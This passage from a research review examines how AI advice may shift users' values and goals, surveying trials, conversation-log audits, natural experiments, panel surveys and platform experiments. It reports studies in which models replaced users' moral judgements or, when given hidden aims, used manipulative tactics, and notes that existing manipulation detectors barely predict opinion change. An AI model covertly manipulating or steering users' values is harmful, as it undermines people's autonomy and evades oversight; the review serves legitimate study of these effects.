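| Kirk and colleagues, longer trial | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | 89% of 2,028 | Desire for AI companionship |
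| Akbulut and colleagues | 15–20 minutes a day for 5 days | 992 | Willingness to seek advice from AI or people |

None of these trials reports value priorities or life goals among its main outcomes. Neither does *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial that followed users of a well-being app over a semester and measured outcomes such as mindfulness and flourishing. No trial lasting several weeks seems to have tracked people's values or life goals, at least among the preprints where much of this research first appears.

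Adding such a measure would take little extra work. If Kirk and colleagues had given their participants a short values questionnaire at the start and again two weeks after the last conversation, they could have compared about 900 people who discussed emotional subjects with about 900 who discussed politics. A comparison of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. A weekly shift of 0.05 with an *r* of 0.9 would reach 0.17 in four weeks and still be about 0.14 after the two-week gap, just large enough to detect.

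## Measuring shifts across a whole population of users

Nobody would notice a friend's priorities shifting by 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial with 900 people in each group would probably miss it too. Across a population, a shift that small can still change many decisions. Suppose that ambition follows a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain point on it would move to another city for a promotion. If AI advice raised everyone's ambition by 0.05 standard deviations, the number of extra movers would depend on where that point lies:

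| Would move before | Would move after | Extra movers per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | 2.0 million |
| 15.9% | 17.1% | 1.2 million |
| 2.3% | 2.6% | 280,000 |

The totals are large because everyone moves in the same direction. If a million people each ask a different friend, who shifts them by half a standard deviation in a random direction, the average typically moves by about 0.0005 standard deviations. If they all ask one AI model that shifts each person by 0.05 standard deviations in the same direction, the average moves a hundred times as far. Using several models may not help much, since the six models in *DeliberationBench* had much the same influence on opinions.

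Researchers can rarely decide at random who in a population uses AI, so they rely mostly on conversation logs, natural experiments and surveys.

### Moving together and becoming alike

A population's average can move without people becoming more alike, and people can become more alike without the average moving. A simple model shows why. Suppose AI advice moves each person's priority, *x*, a fraction *λ* of the way towards a point *m* that the system's answers favour:

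$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,(m - x)$$

The average then moves by *λ* times its distance from *m*, and the standard deviation shrinks to 1 − *λ* of what it was. If priorities start with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, different kinds of influence have these effects:

| What the advice does | New average | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Raises everyone by 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.50 |
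| Moves everyone a tenth of the way to 8 | 5.3 | 1.35 |
| Moves everyone a tenth of the way to 5 | 5.0 | 1.35 |
| Moves everyone a tenth further away from 5 | 5.0 | 1.65 |

A researcher who tracked only the average couldn't tell the first two rows apart and would see no change in the last two. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues looked most like the first row, because people shifted together right after the conversations without becoming more alike.

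When people's priorities converge, measurement error hides part of the change because careless answers still vary. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, a 10% fall in the standard deviation of true scores appears as a fall of about 7% in measured scores. The overall spread can also stay the same while people become more alike within two groups and the groups move apart, so researchers should look at the shape of the distribution too.

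### What conversation logs can show

AI companies have records of what their users ask and what the systems answer. *Who's in Charge?* used 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, over about a week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for three kinds of risk in conversations. A conversation might lead a user to false beliefs, replace her value judgements with the AI system's, or lead her to act against her own values. They call these reality distortion potential, value judgement distortion potential and action distortion potential. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of risk in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

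For value judgements, the rating depends mainly on how far the user leaves them to the system. It is "none" if the system helps her clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. One example of "moderate" is a user who asks repeatedly, over eight messages, whether she has behaved selfishly in a conflict about her sister's wedding. "Severe" means she systematically treats the system's moral judgement as better than her own.

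Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe value judgement distortion potential was rarer, but still above 0.01%. If there are 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assumed, between 10,000 and 76,000 of them would have severe value judgement distortion potential. In the moderate and severe cases, the system most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner toxic. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them.

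To validate Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is good enough for broad comparisons. For instance, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. It is much weaker support for the rarest categories. Suppose 0.03% of conversations are truly severe and the classifier wrongly flags another 0.02%. Two in five flagged conversations would then be false alarms, and a check of 50 conversations would be unlikely to reveal such a rare error. The classifier can also miss cases. In a separate test, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe on at least one kind of risk.

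### Shifts that leave no trace in the log

These rates describe risky conversations, which may not change the user's values. The researchers also looked for signs of what they call actualized distortion, such as a user writing that she should have listened to her intuition. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgements.

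That last result is very weak evidence that nobody's values changed. The method can detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognises the harm and mentions it in the same conversation. If the woman with the job offer came to care more about her career and was glad of it, or never noticed, she would have nothing to complain about. If she regretted it a month later, she might tell a friend instead, or start a new conversation, which the researchers couldn't have linked to the old one. They also found no clear example on which to test this classifier. (It must have flagged some cases in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, because the researchers report that users liked those less than average.)

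The scheme can also miss a shift when the AI system behaves well. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the models took no side, yet people's value priorities still shifted for a while. The scheme would presumably have rated most of those conversations "none".

Software that looks for manipulative language doesn't solve this problem. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to put career or quality of life first. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as that overworking can improve life outcomes, from 0 to 100. The researchers then scored every conversation on nine measures from existing methods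 for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion.

Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's ratings moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated only weakly (0.14). Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still work as intended, since a text can be manipulative without changing anyone's mind.

AI models that read the conversation and predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Their typical error was still 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so guessing the average change every time would have been almost as accurate. Some of the error is unavoidable, because people use a slider inconsistently and a model can't predict that from a transcript.

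Most of the statements were means-end beliefs, and participants rated them right after one conversation, so it isn't yet known whether any detector can identify a changed goal. A company could find out by asking a random sample of consenting users about their values and beliefs, asking again some weeks later, and checking which features of their conversations predict the changes. Until someone does this, researchers can use logs to measure how often people ask an AI system for moral verdicts, but not how often the answers change what people care about.

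### Releases, outages and bans

In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who has access to AI, or when. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as one. It measures how often podcast speakers used words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", in unscripted conversation.

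Almost everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so the researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Instead, they compared words. For each word, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same course before the release. They matched words on past use rather than meaning because ChatGPT would probably have affected words with similar meanings too.

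In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control in the second year after ChatGPT's release (95% interval 22% to 63%). It later fell below the control, while the increases in "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" persisted. Coincidence is less likely because the words ChatGPT favours most tended to rise most, and because Yakura and colleagues found almost no effect when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates as pretend release dates.

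Word choice is very different from a goal, but both checks would also work for values. Researchers could record in advance which values an AI system's answers favour, then test whether those values gain most after the system's release and whether they were already gaining before. This would be difficult because a values survey may provide only one reading a year for nineteen values, whereas the podcasts provided one a month for thousands of words. Many other events during the year could also change people's values.

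Outages are more frequent and close to random. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used them to study learning. If a student worked on a question from 9 to 11 and ChatGPT was down from 9.30 to 10, she counted as having lost 30 minutes of access. Outages have nothing to do with how ambitious a student is, so the comparison is fair. But an outage ends too soon to undo a lasting change in goals. Outages would better suit a study of temporary emphasis, which could compare people who had to make a decision during an outage with people who made one the day before.

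*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, explains why a sudden loss of access to AI, such as a ban, can be more informative than gradual uptake. People choose when to adopt a tool, partly for reasons that also affect the outcome, and early adopters have had longer to change. A ban affects everyone at once, whatever their reasons for using AI. *Beyond Code* describes an earlier study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, which found no significant overall change in Italian programmers' output, though only over a short period.

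If users' values stay the same after an AI ban, AI may never have changed them, or it may have changed them in a way that lasted. Studies that ask long-term users to stop have the same limitation. Some people will also get round the ban, and researchers need a survey that was already running before it started.

When a company launches a service in one country after another, researchers can compare countries that have access with those still waiting. This works only if the launch order is unrelated to how values were already changing in those countries. A company that starts with its most enthusiastic markets would break that condition.

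### Are users' ideas becoming more alike?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used the release of new model versions as another natural experiment, to test whether AI systems and their users reinforce each other's opinions. A model learns opinions from people and repeats them to users. A user who takes a model's answer as independent confirmation counts her own opinion twice and becomes more confident in it, and the next version of the model may learn from that confidence.

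In their mathematical version, one AI system and *N* − 1 people are trying to estimate the same quantity. The system gives each person's opinion a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the system's answer a weight of *λ*₂. The whole group ends up confident in a false answer if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side measures how much an opinion is amplified on one trip from the people to the system and back. When it is above 1, the amplified opinion grows faster than new evidence can correct it. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to reach that point. The condition gets easier to meet as the number of people grows, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups. They also mention that fact-checking counteracts the loop.

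For evidence from real users, they turned to WildChat, a public collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted some 5.4 million concepts from it and arranged them in a tree, in which related concepts share a branch. They then measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

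|*T*| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and |*T*<sub>uv</sub>| is the number in the smallest branch that contains both *u* and *v*, two concepts drawn at random from the messages. If random pairs usually have nothing in common, *D* is close to 1. If all the concepts are identical, it is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, *D* would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of a thousand.

The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, their diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, so there was no consistent trend. The results for updates were clearer, with the diversity trend bending downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the date of an update suggests that the update contributed to it.

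Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for user identity, language and other differences. After updates, diversity fell on all six measures they tried, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline on the main measure fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

They call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Other events around the same dates could have changed the trend, and there are only three dates. An update also changes what a model does well and how it words its answers, so users may bring it different tasks or reply to different text. Even if the updates caused the drops, that wouldn't show that models had learned opinions from users and passed them back, because the new versions differed from the old ones in many ways besides having newer human data.

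The measure captures values only indirectly. Two people who argue opposite sides of abortion may use the same concepts and so look alike. A person who asks about religion this month and tax next month will seem to have changed interests, though her priorities may be the same. A fall in *D* could therefore mean that people are talking about fewer subjects but still disagree as much as ever.

### Following the same people with surveys

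Researchers can survey people about their values directly. If they survey new people every year, they can see how the average changes but not whose values changed. In a panel survey, they question the same people each time, so they can compare those who started using AI with those who didn't.

Good panel studies of AI use and values are hard to find, but suitable questions already exist. The questionnaire that Akbulut and colleagues used in their five-day trial includes a short version of Schwartz's survey, in which people rate values from 0 (opposed to their principles) to 8 (of supreme importance). The questionnaire also includes questions about how important it is to people to make progress on personal goals in different areas of life over the next five years.

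The main problem is that values affect who uses AI. Ambitious people may take it up sooner because it helps them at work. Comparing each person with her own earlier answers removes any difference that was there from the start, but not a difference that was already growing. These invented figures show the average importance of career, from 0 to 10, for people who started using AI between the second and third surveys and for people who never did:

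| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI after the second survey | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Never used AI | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

At the third survey, the new users' ratings are 1.0 point higher than the others', but AI doesn't account for all of that gap. The gap has grown by 0.2 since the second survey, because the new users' ratings rose by 0.3 and the others' by 0.1. It had also grown by 0.2 the year before, when nobody in either group used AI. Most likely, the new users were already becoming more ambitious and took up AI along the way. A panel with only the last two surveys would have missed the earlier growth, and the later 0.2 would have looked like an effect of AI.

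Even with three surveys, researchers can't rule out that some other event changed both a person's AI use and her goals. Someone who gets a demanding new job may start using AI and caring more about her career in the same month. To address this, researchers could offer a random half of the panel a free subscription and compare the two halves, as in the encouragement design for trials. They should also record what people use AI for, because a user who only checks grammar gets little advice that could affect her goals.

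### When non-users change too

AI advice can also affect people who never use AI, because they work with, marry and listen to people who do. If the woman becomes more ambitious after months of AI advice, her partner may become more ambitious too, or may come to resent ambition. Researchers call such effects spillovers. The podcast study would include spillovers, because a speaker may have picked up "delve" from a colleague rather than from ChatGPT.

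Spillovers from users to non-users make a comparison between the two groups misleading. Suppose AI advice raises the importance users place on their careers by 0.10 standard deviations, and their influence raises it by 0.04 among non-users. The comparison gives an effect of 0.06, but if 80% of people are users, the population average has risen by 0.088. If non-users instead react against the change and their average falls by 0.04, the comparison gives 0.14, but the population average has risen by only 0.072.

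To measure spillovers, researchers can randomise in two steps. They first randomly choose which towns or companies will get free access to an AI adviser, then randomly choose 80% of the people in those places to receive it. They compare the people left out with people in towns or companies where nobody received it, and any difference between the two groups is spillover.

This design needs more participants because people in the same town resemble each other. If differences between towns account for just 1% of the variation in people's answers, a study with 200 people per town needs about three times as many participants as one that randomises individuals. The design also needs places where few people already use AI, which are becoming scarce.

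### What a platform experiment can detect

A company can randomise far more easily on its own service, by giving different users different versions of a model. Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are well placed to do this. If a company surveyed 20,000 users of each version, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations between the groups' priorities.

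Researchers ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. One, led by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and published in *Nature* in 2023, involved 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers cut the posts that some of them saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party.

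That is good evidence that a change of this size, over three months, has little effect on individual users' attitudes, but it doesn't show that Facebook itself has none. Both groups had used the site for years and still did, so any effect that they shared or that had already built up would cancel out. The experiment also changed only a small share of feeds, and participants' friends mostly kept their usual ones, so it can't measure how people might have posted and talked differently if everyone's feed had changed at once.

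An AI company that compared two versions of its model would face the same limits. To detect an effect that both versions share, it would need a group with no access or much less access, and it has little commercial reason to create one. Usage data alone wouldn't be enough either, since clicks and ratings measure what people choose and like. In the feedback data that *Who's in Charge?* examined, users rated conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential more positively than average.

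### Who holds the data

The people best able to study these shifts work for the companies whose products may be causing them. *Who's in Charge?* provides its prompts and rating schemes so that others can repeat the analysis on other services. But outsiders can't check the published rates without access to the conversations, and a company can decide which questions to study and which results to release.

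The conversations contain people's health problems, quarrels, politics and religion, and removing names doesn't always prevent someone from recognising the writer, so there are good reasons not to hand them over. In the Claude.ai study, automated classifiers processed the transcripts, and the researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations. This protects users but also limits the research. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone's priorities over time. Claude.ai also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had chosen to rate to study trends over a year. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

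One way to reconcile privacy with independent research is for the company to run outside researchers' analyses on its own systems. The researchers would register their questions and write the code, and the company would release only averages for large groups. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the code unchanged and reported every result.

Following individuals requires their consent. Volunteers could let researchers link their conversations to regular surveys of their values, with the right to withdraw and have all their data deleted. Volunteers differ from other users, so the company would need to report how their use of the AI compares with everyone else's. Qiu and colleagues also suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen participants. This would let researchers run an experiment on an existing service without the company's help, but only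 with people willing to install the extension.
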